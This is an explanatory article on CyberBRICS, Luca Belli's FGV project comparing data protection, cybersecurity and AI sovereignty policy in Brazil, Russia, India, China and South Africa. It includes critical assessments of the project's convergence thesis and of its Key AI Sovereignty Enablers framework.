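# CyberBRICS: Luca Belli's comparative study of digital and AI policy in the BRICS countries

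## What is CyberBRICS, and how does it work?

CyberBRICS is a research project that compares digital law and policy in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It belongs to the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), a research centre at the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. Luca Belli, professor of digital governance and regulation at the school, directs both the centre and the project. CyberBRICS's *About Us* lists its aims as mapping existing regulations, identifying good practices and developing policy suggestions. The project covers three areas: cybersecurity and personal data; connectivity and digital transformation (internet access and the move of public services online); and artificial intelligence (AI) governance and industrial policy.

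One reason to study these countries is that they hold over 40% of the world's people, about 3.2 billion. Belli (2025), in *Understanding the BRICS countries, their digital cooperation, and their emerging data protection*, also argues that the experience of large emerging economies is a more realistic guide for much of the Global South, or "Global Majority" (the project uses both names for the countries outside the rich West), than European law. In much of this group, he writes, people do not know what rights they have over their data, companies do not know how to comply, and regulators lack money and trained staff. A government that copies a European law there meets problems that European governments are not used to. His argument seems right for Brazil, India and South Africa, but it is less obvious for China, whose administrative capacity few low-income states could match.

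### The BRICS

Jim O'Neill, an economist at Goldman Sachs, coined "BRICs" in 2001 as a label for four large, fast-growing economies, with no alliance in mind. The four governments met informally in 2006, held their first summit in Russia in 2009 and admitted South Africa in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have joined since 2024. Other countries, including Nigeria and Malaysia, have a looser status as partners. Belli describes BRICS as a club. It has no constitution, no headquarters and no power to make binding rules, and its only standing institution is a development bank. Its summits produce declarations and each member makes its own laws, so there is no BRICS data law or AI act to study.

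The leaders were slow to address digital matters in those declarations. Belli found neither "digital" nor "cyber" in their joint statement of 2009; the two terms appear 27 times in the declaration of the 2024 summit in Kazan. The leaders first called for common norms on the security of information technology at their Durban summit in March 2013, according to a preface to Belli's *CyberBRICS* (2021) by Sergio Suchodolski, a former strategy director of the BRICS bank. Belli gives much of the credit for the growing attention to Edward Snowden, the former contractor whose disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 included the tapping of the Brazilian president's phone. But the first Snowden stories appeared some ten weeks after the Durban summit, so the disclosures probably sped up a concern that the governments already had.

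Although BRICS has enlarged, most of the project's studies cover only the five original members. The 2025 volume on personal data gives each of the five a chapter, but covers the newer members only in a few lines of a table and briefly in the conclusion.

### From a workshop to a research programme

The name CyberBRICS is older than the project, which began in 2018, as Jiang and Belli (2024) confirm in their *Acknowledgments* to a later book. Belli and Gonzalez (2017), in *IGF 2017 WS #261 CyberBRICS*, proposed a workshop under that name for the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. According to Digital Watch's *CyberBRICS* (2017), the session on 19 December 2017 covered current developments in the five countries, their governments' priorities and what to expect over the next five or six years.

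CyberBRICS launched publicly on 1 February 2019, at a panel during the annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels. Belli announced the launch in a mailing-list message, *CyberBRICS kickoff at CPDP* (2019), which also introduced the first research fellows. The law school in Rio held its first CyberBRICS seminar, on cybersecurity and data protection, on 4 June 2019.

The project spent its early years on data protection and cybersecurity. On 23 January 2020, Belli returned to the Brussels conference with a map of data protection law in the five countries and a preview of a book on cybersecurity. FGV's *Event brings together international experts to discuss data protection regulation in BRICS* advertised both. That May, he submitted a paper to the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies at its invitation. *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries* (Belli, 2020) examined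 whether the five countries' data laws were becoming similar enough for "legal interoperability", which allows data and services to cross borders without identical rules on each side. Springer published the cybersecurity book on 5 January 2021.

In *A Multidimensional Approach to Cybersecurity for the BRICS*, Belli (2021) announced the next strand, on internet access and digital public services, as the work plan for 2020 and 2021. But Springer did not list the resulting book, *SmartBRICS*, until January 2026.

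Meanwhile the project took up digital sovereignty, which has since become its main theme. The term has no settled meaning, as Belli notes at the start of *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS*, written with Min Jiang, a communication scholar who was the project's first China fellow. Broadly, it is a state's authority and practical capacity to govern the digital systems used on its territory. In his work with Jiang, Belli defines it as the capacity to decide, with real power and control, how digital services, data, infrastructure and technical protocols take shape. This definition emphasizes capacity. A government that passes a strict law on cloud storage has the authority, but it lacks most of the capacity if its own records sit on servers that a foreign company runs and its officials cannot inspect. Digital sovereignty also doesn't require a country to build everything at home, and a discussion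 paper in Portuguese on the CyberBRICS site explicitly distinguishes it from digital autarky.

CyberBRICS covered AI from the start, but at first only as a minor topic. In 2019 two scholars associated with the project wrote on its blog about what "ethical AI" leaves out when seen from India, and in 2021 two researchers at the centre complained that Brazil's national AI strategy was hardly a strategy. AI became central in 2023, when Belli published a chapter with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on the "Key AI Sovereignty Enablers", his list of what a country needs to understand, develop and regulate AI for itself. He then edited *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* with Walter Gaspar, and the 2024 fellowship programme focused on AI, cloud computing and digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems that the state runs or steers, such as a national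 payment system). An older FGV Rio Law page lists the project's fields as cybersecurity, internet access and the digitisation of government bodies; AI governance and industrial policy were added later. The project also does some work on competition law, for which the centre and the BRICS Competition Law and Policy Centre convened a workshop in Rio in November 2025.

### How a study is made

CyberBRICS puts the same questions to researchers who know each country and sets their answers side by side. Its 2020 map, *Data Protection across BRICS countries*, for example, consists of numbered questions, each answered for every country in turn. The first asks which national laws regulate the collection and use of personal data. The answer for Brazil lists the general data protection law of 2018 and four older statutes that also bear on privacy, covering telecommunications, criminal identification,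 freedom of information and civil rights on the internet.

The books follow a similar structure but give the authors more room. *CyberBRICS* divides cybersecurity into five dimensions: data protection, consumer protection, cybercrime, the protection of public order, and cyberdefence. Each country has an analysis by one fellow and an accompanying country report, and Belli compares the countries in the opening chapter.

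The 2025 volume on personal data has a stricter format, with every author following what Belli calls a "core structure". Each chapter begins with the country's legal system and its record on human rights and the rule of law, then covers related laws, the data protection statute itself, and the bodies that supervise and apply it. An annex contains an English translation of the law, so readers can check the author's account against the text. The opening part on human rights is meant to show how the rules work in practice, but Belli asks readers not to expect a grading of governments. He describes the volume's purpose as an account of the five systems "from BRICS perspectives".

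Most of the researchers come through a fellowship. CyberBRICS's *Call For Applications* for 2024 offered five places of up to six months at the law school, preferably for nationals of BRICS countries or people affiliated with universities there. Fellows with a doctorate received 8,500 reais a month, and those with a master's degree received 7,500. In return, they kept office hours in Rio, taught a few classes, and committed to a minimum number of publications and presentations. More than forty other scholars are more loosely associated with the project. In a 2021 conference speech in Wuzhen, China, published as *The Role of Think Tanks in the Digital Era*, Belli said the team included lawyers, sociologists, engineers and data scientists, and sought comments from officials, companies and civil society groups as it worked.

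The project also has institutional partners in the other four countries:

- **Russia:** the Higher School of Economics, Moscow.
- **India:** Jindal Global Law School and the Centre for Internet and Society.
- **China:** Fudan University, Shanghai, and the University of Hong Kong.
- **South Africa:** Nelson Mandela University and Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute. Earlier lists had the University of Cape Town.

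Most of the national reports, at least in the first book, did not come from the partner institutions. Of the five country authors, only Andrey Shcherbovich, who wrote on Russia, worked at one. Jiang, who wrote on China, teaches at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Anja Kovacs, who wrote on India, runs the Internet Democracy Project in Delhi. Sagwadi Mabunda, who wrote on South Africa, was a doctoral student at the University of the Western Cape, and Daniel Oppermann, who wrote on Brazil, was a researcher at the University of São Paulo. A chapter is therefore best read as the work of a named specialist and not as the view of a Russian or Chinese university.

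### The books, and what is free to read

The project has published most of its work in six books. Springer released the newest, *AI From the Global Majority*, in 2026.

| Book | Editors | Publisher and year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberBRICS: Cybersecurity Regulations in the BRICS Countries* | Belli | Springer, 2021 | Five dimensions of cybersecurity law, country by country |
| *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* | Jiang and Belli | Cambridge University Press, 2024 | What the five mean by digital sovereignty and how they pursue it |
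| *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* | Belli and Gaspar | Springer, 2024 (Belli's own dating) | AI sovereignty, with transparency and accountability |
| *Personal Data Architectures in the BRICS Countries* | Belli and Gaspar | Oxford University Press, 2025 | Data protection laws and regulators, with the laws in English |
| *SmartBRICS: How the BRICS Countries are Regulating their Digital Transformation* | Belli and Magalhães | Springer, 2026 | Internet access and digital public services |
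| *AI From the Global Majority* | Belli and Gaspar | Springer, 2026 | AI governance, ethics and regulation from the Global South |

*SmartBRICS* is a joint work with the United Nations University's unit on electronic governance. Larissa Magalhães, its co-editor, also coordinated the fellowship programme with Belli.

Almost all of this work is free online. The Cambridge volume is open access. Springer lists the paperback of *CyberBRICS* at about $160, but the CyberBRICS site has a free preprint, along with preprint chapters of the personal data book and *AI From the Global Majority*. These versions lack the publisher's editing, so anyone quoting them should check the wording against the printed book. The site also has the data protection map, country reports on connectivity, a CyberBRICS handbook that condenses the cybersecurity findings, and an occasional bulletin that had reached its twenty-first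 edition.

The translations may be the most useful part for an outsider. They include English texts of the five data protection laws and the team's unofficial English version of Brazil's AI bill 21/2020. Most of the project's material is in English, and a good deal is in Portuguese, including the recent papers on Brazil's digital sovereignty. Some early posts on Russian internet law are also available in Russian.

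### Belli's posts and the project's money

Belli trained in law in Turin and earned a doctorate in public law from Université Panthéon-Assas in Paris. According to FGV Rio Law's *Luca Belli*, he worked on network neutrality for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, before he moved to Rio. He edits *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal, and directs the Latin American edition of the Brussels data protection conference. He is also a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, a body under the Brazilian presidency. The presidency's security cabinet appointed the committee's members on 9 February 2024.

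CyberBRICS lists academics from its partner institutions on its advisory board, along with a Brazilian ambassador, a regional director of the International Telecommunication Union and Suchodolski, formerly of the BRICS bank.

FGV's law school sponsors the project, and American foundations have paid for part of the centre's work. Jiang and Belli write that CTS-FGV used contributions from the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation to cover most of the cost of making the Cambridge book free to read. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte and the University of Salzburg paid the rest. Hannah Draper, an Open Society staff member, sat on the first advisory board, which helped choose the 2019 fellows. The Ford Foundation's *Getulio Vargas Foundation* grant entry records $215,000 to the centre for April 2023 to March 2026, to support exchange among Global South experts on international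 internet and digital policy. The entry does not mention CyberBRICS. Its list of places that benefit includes Brazil, China, India, South Africa and "Worldwide", but not Russia.

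## What do its studies find about data protection and cybersecurity law?

The project's main legal finding is that the five original BRICS members have adopted similar data protection laws, although no treaty obliged them to. In *International Data Privacy Law* (preprint 2022), Belli and Danilo Doneda, a Brazilian data protection scholar, argue that the laws are already similar enough to support legal interoperability. A company that complies at home would then have little extra to do abroad, which would make trade cheaper, and its customers would keep much the same rights wherever their data went.

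### Convergence without a treaty

Belli and Doneda support the thesis by listing what the five countries' laws share. All five define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. They also share core principles: consent, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose given at collection), fair and lawful processing, necessity, data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose needs) and accountability. People in all five countries can see their data, correct it, withdraw consent, and have a company delete data it processed based on that consent. Companies have similar duties, though the laws use different terms for the company that decides how to use the data, such as "data fiduciary" in India and "responsible party" in South Africa. All five laws apply to government bodies, with exceptions, and all five countries have chosen to have a specialised regulator.

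The authors attribute the similarities among the five countries' laws to shared models, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Council of Europe's data protection treaty (Convention 108), and guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Brazil, Russia and South Africa stayed closest to the European models. China and India diverged more, and the authors suggest that their size protected them from outside pressure.

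This explanation makes the finding less remarkable. If the five laws are similar because they all borrow from Europe, the similarity isn't unique to BRICS. The authors acknowledge that most of the shared principles appear in virtually every data protection law. On the same evidence, Brazil's law should be at least as interoperable with Italy's as with China's.

Belli and Doneda also credit each country with innovations that others might copy:

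- Brazil has an advisory council of 23 people alongside its regulator, with members from government, business, unions, research and civil society. It makes no decisions.
- Russia created a category of personal data that anyone may share, but only after the person has given separate and specific consent. The person can stop the sharing at any time.
- India is building consent into software. Intermediaries called consent managers pass encrypted data between companies on a person's instructions and cannot read it themselves. Banks and other financial firms already use a version. The authors worry that the system could oversimplify consent.
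- China requires the largest platforms to set up independent supervisory boards with outside members. It also bans automated price discrimination and protects the data of the dead.
- South Africa protects data about companies as well as people, and its parliament openly invites nominations for the regulator's members.

These innovations are interesting, but they count against the thesis, because each one makes a country's law less like the other four. The article also has little evidence of how they work in practice, such as whether a Chinese platform's supervisory board has ever restrained the platform.

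### The five laws compared

The 2022 article is most out of date on India. It described a 2021 bill that would have required companies to keep a copy of personal data in India and to process "critical" data only there. In 2023, Parliament passed a much more liberal law, which lets companies send data abroad unless the government objects. *Building Bridges to Foster Sustainable Data Flows Amongst the BRICS Countries* (Gaspar and Belli, 2025), the closing chapter of the project's volume on personal data, provides the newer comparison. The table below follows that chapter, with some details on transfers from the 2022 article, and shows the law at about the end of 2024.

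| | Brazil (LGPD, 2018) | Russia (Law 152-FZ, 2006) | India (2023 Act) | China (PIPL, 2021) | South Africa (POPIA, 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Reaches firms abroad | Reaches firms abroad | Reaches firms abroad | Reaches firms abroad | Only firms based in the country or using means there; also protects companies' data |
| **Legal bases** | Consent, or other grounds of equal rank | Consent, or others such as state functions | Consent, or listed uses such as state services | Consent, or one of six other grounds | Consent, among other grounds |
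| **Regulator** | Independent in law; Justice Ministry sets its budget | Part of the government | Planned board, not yet set up | Part of the government | Independent; answers to parliament |
| **State exemptions** | Public safety, defence, state security, criminal investigation | Security laws give broad access | Government may exempt any agency | Special rules for state bodies; security laws give broad access | National security and crime, if other laws have adequate safeguards |
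| **Transfers abroad** | Adequate protection, consent, contract clauses, corporate rules, certification | Adequate protection, written consent, treaty, contract with the person | Free unless the government restricts them | Usually consent, plus a security assessment, certification or standard contract | Adequate law, binding agreement, corporate rules, consent |
| **Localisation** | None | Data of Russian citizens, since 2015 | Some sectors, such as payments | Disputed (see below) | None for personal data |

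"Adequate protection" here means the destination country's law is about as strict as the sending country's. In Brazil and Russia, the regulator decides which countries qualify.

India's government issued the Act's implementing rules in November 2025 but delayed most of the duties on companies for eighteen months. In the free preprint of the project's 2025 chapter, the table on government processing still cites a section of the old bill as if it were law.

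On data localisation, the duty to keep data in the country, Belli and his co-authors repeatedly say that all personal data must stay in China unless the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, decides otherwise. But Belli, Gaspar and Singh Jaswant (2024), in *Data Sovereignty and Data Transfers as Fundamental Elements of Digital Transformation*, also cite Article 40 of the Chinese law for a narrower duty, which covers critical information and personal data above a set quantity. The narrower reading seems right, because a general duty would be hard to reconcile with Article 38, which lets a company export data by signing a standard contract.

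### Sending customer records abroad

Suppose a Brazilian retailer wants a foreign company to analyse its customer records and send back a credit score for each customer. The data crosses a border twice, and Brazilian law applies the same rules to the outbound transfer whichever country the retailer chooses. If Brazil's regulator has not recognised the destination's data protection as adequate, the retailer needs another legal ground for the transfer. It could use, for example, approved contract clauses or specific consent from each customer, and with a million customers it would choose the clauses.

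**India** is the easiest destination. Its Act allows transfers abroad by default, so the scores can go straight back. The main exceptions apply to specific sectors. For instance, the central bank requires payment system providers to store payment data in India. Section 17 also lifts most of the Act's duties when an Indian company processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. This leaves the Brazilian customers with few rights under Indian law against the company that holds their records, so they must rely on the retailer and its contract.

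In **South Africa**, the retailer may itself come under the local law, because it uses means of processing in the country. The scores can return under a binding agreement. South African law, unlike Brazilian law, protects companies' data, so if some of the retailer's customers are companies, the agreement would probably have to give them protection that they lack at home.

**Russia** requires companies to process Russian citizens' data on servers in the country, but this hardly matters for a Brazilian customer list. Whether the Russian company can send the scores back to Brazil depends on Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Russia treats every party to Convention 108 as providing adequate data protection, and Roskomnadzor has added other countries, including South Africa, Angola and Tunisia. If Brazil is on the list, the company can send the scores back; otherwise it needs another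 ground, such as each customer's written consent. Contract clauses do not help, because Belli and Doneda's comparison does not list them among Russia's grounds for transfer.

**China** looks the hardest in the project's account, but that account is out of date for the retailer's case. It classes sending the scores back as an export, which usually requires consent and then either a state security assessment, certification or the government's standard contract. In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration exempted data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, provided nobody adds Chinese personal data or "important data". A Chinese retailer sending its own customers' records to Brazil would still ordinarily need consent and one of those three steps.

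So the transfer is probably possible in all four countries, which gives the thesis some support. But the retailer needs separate legal advice for each country, no single contract satisfies all four, and none of their regulators has to accept a decision by Brazil's. The outcome depends much more on a Russian list, an Indian exemption for outsourcing and a Chinese exemption for data in transit than on the shared principles. The larger problem is what can happen to the records while they are abroad.

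### Regulators, courts and state access

Roskomnadzor and the Cyberspace Administration are both part of their governments and also control online content. Gaspar and Belli acknowledge the criticism that neither is independent. They also see an advantage in such "super-regulators", because a government can add a department for AI or online platforms without building a new agency. They have a point, since setting up a new regulator can be slow. South Africa, the only one of the five countries with what they call a genuinely independent regulator, passed its law in 2013 and did not bring it fully into force until July 2021. But saving time does not make up for a lack of independence when the regulator might have to rule against the government it belongs to.

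On state access to data, the 2025 chapter is much franker than the 2022 article. Belli and Doneda had set the matter aside, writing that their aim was not to analyse how BRICS governments misuse personal data. Gaspar and Belli call it "a crucial point of tension" for interoperability and go through the countries one by one:

- In China, security, intelligence and counter-espionage laws allow access on grounds as broad as "public security" and "societal interests", with too little independent oversight.
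- In Russia, the Federal Security Service can obtain stored data without telling the person concerned, who may never learn of it and has few ways to object.
- In India, the central government can exempt any agency from the Act on grounds that include state security, public order and friendly relations with foreign states.
- Brazil's law excludes public safety, defence and criminal investigation and leaves them to a separate statute, which did not exist when the authors wrote. Older laws still require a judge's approval for much of this access.
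- South Africa has a similar exclusion, and critics have faulted its interception law for weak safeguards.

For China, the authors rely on a study of government access to data that Jan Czarnocki and colleagues prepared for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. They also cite it for the view that Russian and Chinese protections are not equivalent to those of countries with independent regulators. If that is right, a Brazilian customer can't infer much about actual protection in Russia or China from the similar wording of the laws.

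The five countries also differ in how far their courts have protected privacy and personal data. India's Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy in 2017, in a case about Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Brazil's Supreme Court recognised a right to data protection in 2020, and South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled the country's interception law unconstitutional. The studies report no comparable judgment from Russia or China, and Russia left the European human rights system in 2022.

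Belli and colleagues' most forceful reply is that the West is no better placed to judge. They cite the *Schrems* cases, in which the EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance powers. They also reject a division of the world into rights-respecting democracies and authoritarian states. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but it undermines the interoperability thesis. *Schrems* showed that state access can stop data flows even between close allies, and such access should be a bigger obstacle between Brazil and Russia.

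The 2024 study does address the conflict in principle. It defines data sovereignty as the capacity to understand how and why data is processed and by whom, to develop the means to process it, and to regulate that processing effectively. The authors apply the idea to individuals as well as states, and say that some BRICS governments' access to data is "almost antithetic" to people's control over their own information. In their view, legitimate sovereignty does not include unchecked access. They also doubt the value of localisation, citing the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argues that keeping data in the country does not stop foreign spying because agencies can break into networks remotely. It also gives attackers a single target and makes domestic surveillance easier. Localisation has an economic cost as well. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that open data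 flows could raise GDP by up to 0.5% in Brazil and 2.6% in South Africa through connected devices alone, though its members have an obvious interest in the result.

### The proposed remedy

Gaspar and Belli describe four ways to make data flow more easily within BRICS: a binding treaty, recognition of one another's laws as adequate, model contract clauses, and recognition of multinational companies' internal rules. They favour the clauses as the most realistic option and include a draft in an annex. The 2024 study recommends the same approach, citing model clauses from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and a network of Ibero-American regulators as precedents.

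They are right that a treaty would be slow. China, Brazil and Russia took an active part in the World Trade Organization's talks on e-commerce, which cover data flows, while India and South Africa stayed out, so the five did not agree on whether to negotiate. Enlargement makes agreement harder. Gaspar and Belli find that most of the new members have data protection laws, but Iran has only a draft from 2018, which would require its citizens' data to be kept in Iran or in foreign data centres that the authorities approve.

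Clauses could authorise transfers from Russia only after Russia changed its law, or at least its practice. They would also bind only the companies that sign them. A Russian processor can promise the Brazilian retailer to keep its records confidential, but that promise offers little protection when the security service asks for them. The clauses would usefully cut paperwork but would not reduce state access to the data.

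In 2022 Belli and Doneda wrote that the five frameworks were "already compatible". By 2025 Gaspar and Belli were describing "significant gaps and divergences" and treating interoperability as an ambition. The later view is easier to defend, because there would be less need for a remedy if the frameworks were already compatible.

### Cybersecurity

The 2021 book *CyberBRICS* takes a broad view of cybersecurity, from consumer protection to cyberdefence. The breadth matters because the five governments disagree about what cybersecurity is for. For Russia and China, "information security" includes control of what people read and say online. They promoted this view through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body whose draft code of conduct for states dates from 2011.

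The five countries are alike mostly in their motives and problems. All five governments came to see dependence on foreign technology as a security risk, especially after the Snowden disclosures. Their citizens' data has also proved vulnerable to large leaks. Belli and colleagues cite one in Brazil that affected 223 million people and one in India that reportedly affected 815 million Aadhaar holders.

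The countries' approaches differ a good deal, and China's is the most elaborate. Its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which dates from 1994, requires network operators to grade their systems from 1 to 5 by the damage a failure could do, with much stricter duties from level 3 upwards. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made compliance with the scheme a statutory duty and required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and important data in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 extended the storage requirement to "important data" more generally and left regions and ministries to list what counts as important.

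Russia required data localisation two years before China's 2017 law, and the 2024 study suggests that China took the idea from Russia. Russia has since tried to make its part of the internet able to run separately from the rest. *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries* (2024), a Cambridge University Press blog post about the book of the same name, describes this policy as digital autarky and warns of isolation and authoritarian control. Belli and colleagues doubt that Russia can repeat what China did, because China built its filtered network in the early 2000s, before its citizens depended on the open internet, whereas Russians had long been used to it by the 2020s.

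Belli and colleagues call it too simple to sort states into two camps on these questions, as outside scholars usually have. André Barrinha and Thomas Renard, for example, contrast defenders of an "open and free internet" with states that put "cyber sovereignty" first, a group that includes Russia and China. Belli and colleagues point out that the EU now talks of digital sovereignty too, and that the US Congress has legislated to force the sale of TikTok. These examples show some Western governments moving towards positions they used to criticise, but not Brazil, India and South Africa moving towards Russia and China. Belli and Doneda themselves expected the five BRICS countries to cooperate at two speeds, with those three on one side and "the China-Russia duo" on the other.

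Belli's claim that the five countries are converging on cybersecurity relies heavily on the BRICS summit of September 2021, which he and Doneda call a milestone. In the New Delhi declaration, the leaders stressed the importance of "legal frameworks of cooperation" on security in the use of information technology. They also acknowledged work towards considering proposals, including one for an agreement among the five governments, but did not promise an agreement. They had already used almost the same words about legal frameworks at their Brasília summit in 2019, and their declarations had mentioned the idea of an agreement since the Xiamen summit of 2017. These passages concerned the security of information technology, not the privacy of individuals. Belli and Doneda suggest that a BRICS data protection framework could answer the leaders' call, but governments could just as well answer it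 with a pact between their security services, which would do nothing for the Brazilian retailer's customers.

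## How does it judge whether a country controls its AI?

CyberBRICS judges a country's control over AI using Belli's eight Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE), of which regulation is only one. *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil* (Belli, 2023) defines AI sovereignty as a country's ability to "understand, develop and regulate AI systems". The emphasis on capacity comes from Belli's work on digital sovereignty. Belli argues that without this capacity, a country cannot keep control and self-determination over the systems it uses.

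### Eight enablers in one stack

The enablers are data, algorithms and models, computing capacity, meaningful connectivity (reliable, affordable internet access for everyone), electricity, digital literacy, cybersecurity, and the regulation of AI risk. Belli treats them as layers of one "AI Sovereignty Stack" because they depend on each other. Training a model takes data, computers and power, and a regulator cannot check the result without skilled people. A decision about one layer can also damage another. He argues that in Brazil, the way phone companies price mobile plans affects who has the data to train AI.

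Belli therefore thinks legislators are wrong to write AI laws while ignoring the other enablers. He wants the authorities in charge of each enabler to share information with one another and with the regulators of competition, consumer protection, finance, energy and telecoms.

Belli wants countries to have several suppliers and enough skill to understand and adapt what they buy. As with digital sovereignty in general, they don't have to make everything at home. He admits that many countries in the Global South may be unable to build the full stack, and suggests open software as a cheaper way to build part of it. The goal is "a sufficient level of strategic autonomy", but he does not say how much is sufficient.

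Belli says he coined the concept of AI sovereignty in 2023, but in the paper he writes only that it is "not a universally defined concept" and offers his own definition. Scholars had already linked AI to sovereignty. In 2022, Calderaro and Blumfelde published a critique of the EU's hopes for digital sovereignty in AI and security. Belli's list of eight enablers is more likely to be new. He presented it at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, in the preliminary version of Belli and Gaspar's *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment published its version on 29 November, according to a footnote in AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024).

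### Brazil, enabler by enabler

Belli's first test case was his adopted country. The table gives his findings as of 2023.

| Enabler | In Brazil's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | An advanced open data policy; a modern data protection law | Little enforcement, especially on generative AI; a few foreign firms hold most personal data |
| **Algorithms and models** | A pioneering free-software policy from 2003 | The government reversed it in 2016; little public purchasing of Brazilian software; poor access to capital |
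| **Computing capacity** | A revived support programme for chips; the new government halted the sale of Ceitec, which Belli calls Latin America's only chip producer | Foreign cloud services do not always show that they comply with Brazilian law |
| **Meaningful connectivity** | The connected population doubled in a decade; prices fell | Most users mainly have a few zero-rated apps |
| **Electricity** | Self-sufficient and largely renewable | Weak planning; dry years push up prices |
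| **Digital literacy** | A national digital education policy since January 2023 | Little for adults, who never had such teaching at school |
| **Cybersecurity** | Rules for telecoms, banking and electricity; a better place in an international ranking | No general cybersecurity law or national agency |
| **Regulation of AI risk** | An AI bill before Congress | Vague terms, and no clear way to make them specific |

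The most original argument here is about connectivity. Belli writes that more than 70% of connected Brazilians, and around 85% of those on lower incomes, mainly have access to a small set of apps through zero-rating, in which the mobile operator does not count a few chosen apps against the data allowance. Users spend their time on those apps, which are usually the dominant social media platforms. A few foreign companies therefore collect most of the personal data, and Brazilian firms that want to train models on Brazilians' habits have no comparable data.

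Belli cites a 2021 survey, conducted for the consumer organisation Idec, that covered social classes C, D and E, the middle and lower part of Brazil's income scale. It therefore supports the figure on poorer users better than the one on all connected Brazilians. The argument is also stronger for advertising and recommendation systems, where records of what people click and buy are very valuable, than for language models. Language models learn largely from text, much of it on the open web, where zero-rating gives nobody exclusive access.

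Belli says that renewables meet between 70% and 80% of Brazil's annual "energy needs". This is much too high for energy as a whole, which includes fuel for transport and industry. According to Brazil's Energy Research Office, renewables provided about 47% of the total energy supply in 2022, but about 88% of electricity. Belli probably meant electricity, for which the share was about 78% in 2021, a drought year. The correction helps his case, since data centres run on electricity, and the lower share in 2021 supports his warning about dependence on rainfall.

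Belli feared that the flexible wording of Brazil's AI bill would achieve little unless someone turned it into detailed rules. For data protection, Brazil had given that job to a regulator he considered "ineffective by design". The Senate passed the AI bill, 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024. According to *Digital sovereignty and AI governance* (Santos Júnior, 2026), it was still waiting in mid-2026 for an opinion from the rapporteur of a special committee in the lower house. Civil society groups were contesting its exceptions for facial recognition by security forces and the removal of protections for workers.

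### Where Brazil's money goes

Belli also complained that the 2021 national AI strategy put nobody in charge of carrying it out and gave no way to assess progress. The Brazilian AI Plan for 2024–2028, which the government launched in July 2024 and revised in June 2025, is a clear improvement. It has a budget of R$23.03 billion, and a working group of fifteen public bodies reports on it every year.

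Santos Júnior, a researcher at the government's economic research institute, Ipea, examined how the plan divides its money. Close to 60% goes to business innovation and 0.45%, about R$103 million, to regulation and governance. His breakdown by enabler comes from a 2024 CyberBRICS study by Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, which covers the plan's structural investment but not a small set of quick projects. Close to half of this investment goes to algorithms, about 20% each to data and computing, 11% to education, 2% to electricity and 1% to cybersecurity. Connectivity and regulation have no structural allocation of their own.

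By December 2025 the government had secured R$6.47 billion, or 28% of the total, mostly through two state lenders. Of the plan's 54 actions, 25 had produced results. The upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer was reportedly complete, but a promised centre for algorithmic transparency did not yet exist. The plan also includes a "sovereign cloud" for government data, costing around R$1 billion. The proposal allows contracts with foreign cloud providers, so the government could spend some of this money on services that keep it partly dependent on foreign companies, which it wants to avoid.

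Santos Júnior objects that lists like KASE set out what autonomy requires but do not explain why a state builds some enablers and neglects others. He argues that dependent states invest where costs are low and they already have expertise, as Brazil does in algorithms. They avoid expensive layers because those investments pay off only if foreign suppliers keep delivering the other parts. He considers this a rational response to their position rather than bad planning.

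The explanation fits algorithms but not much else in his figures. Computing is very expensive and exposed to foreign export controls, yet it gets about ten times as much money as electricity. Cybersecurity rules and AI regulation are cheap and largely domestic, so by this explanation they should be well funded, but they get almost nothing. The 2% for electricity may also be a poor measure of the state's priorities, because Brazil pays for most of its power stations and transmission lines outside the AI plan.

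Still, the objection is fair. Santos Júnior draws a distinction that KASE lacks, between the sovereignty a government declares, the sovereignty it funds or legislates for, and the sovereignty it exercises. Belli's review of Brazil mixes the three, so a newly adopted education policy counts in the country's favour much as a working power grid does.

### The other four countries

*Towards AI sovereignty* (Vipra, 2025), the most detailed of the other studies, finds that India has real ability but no consistent strategy. Vipra, a CyberBRICS fellow, rates India's computing policy highly: the government set aside about 50 billion rupees (some $584 million) to subsidise AI chips for Indian companies, and in early 2025 was about to open subsidised access to 18,000 of them. Schemes to design and make chips in India have done less well, partly because foreign firms were reluctant to share technology.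 India has 954 million internet subscriptions, but in a survey from 2018–2020 only a third of women had ever been online. The government drafted a national cybersecurity strategy in 2021 but has not adopted it. In March 2024 it told large technology firms to seek permission before releasing AI models, and dropped the demand fifteen days later. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws instead of a new AI act. *India's AI Policy Landscape*, a more recent critique, finds that Indian policy defines the state's discretion more firmly than safeguards for people.

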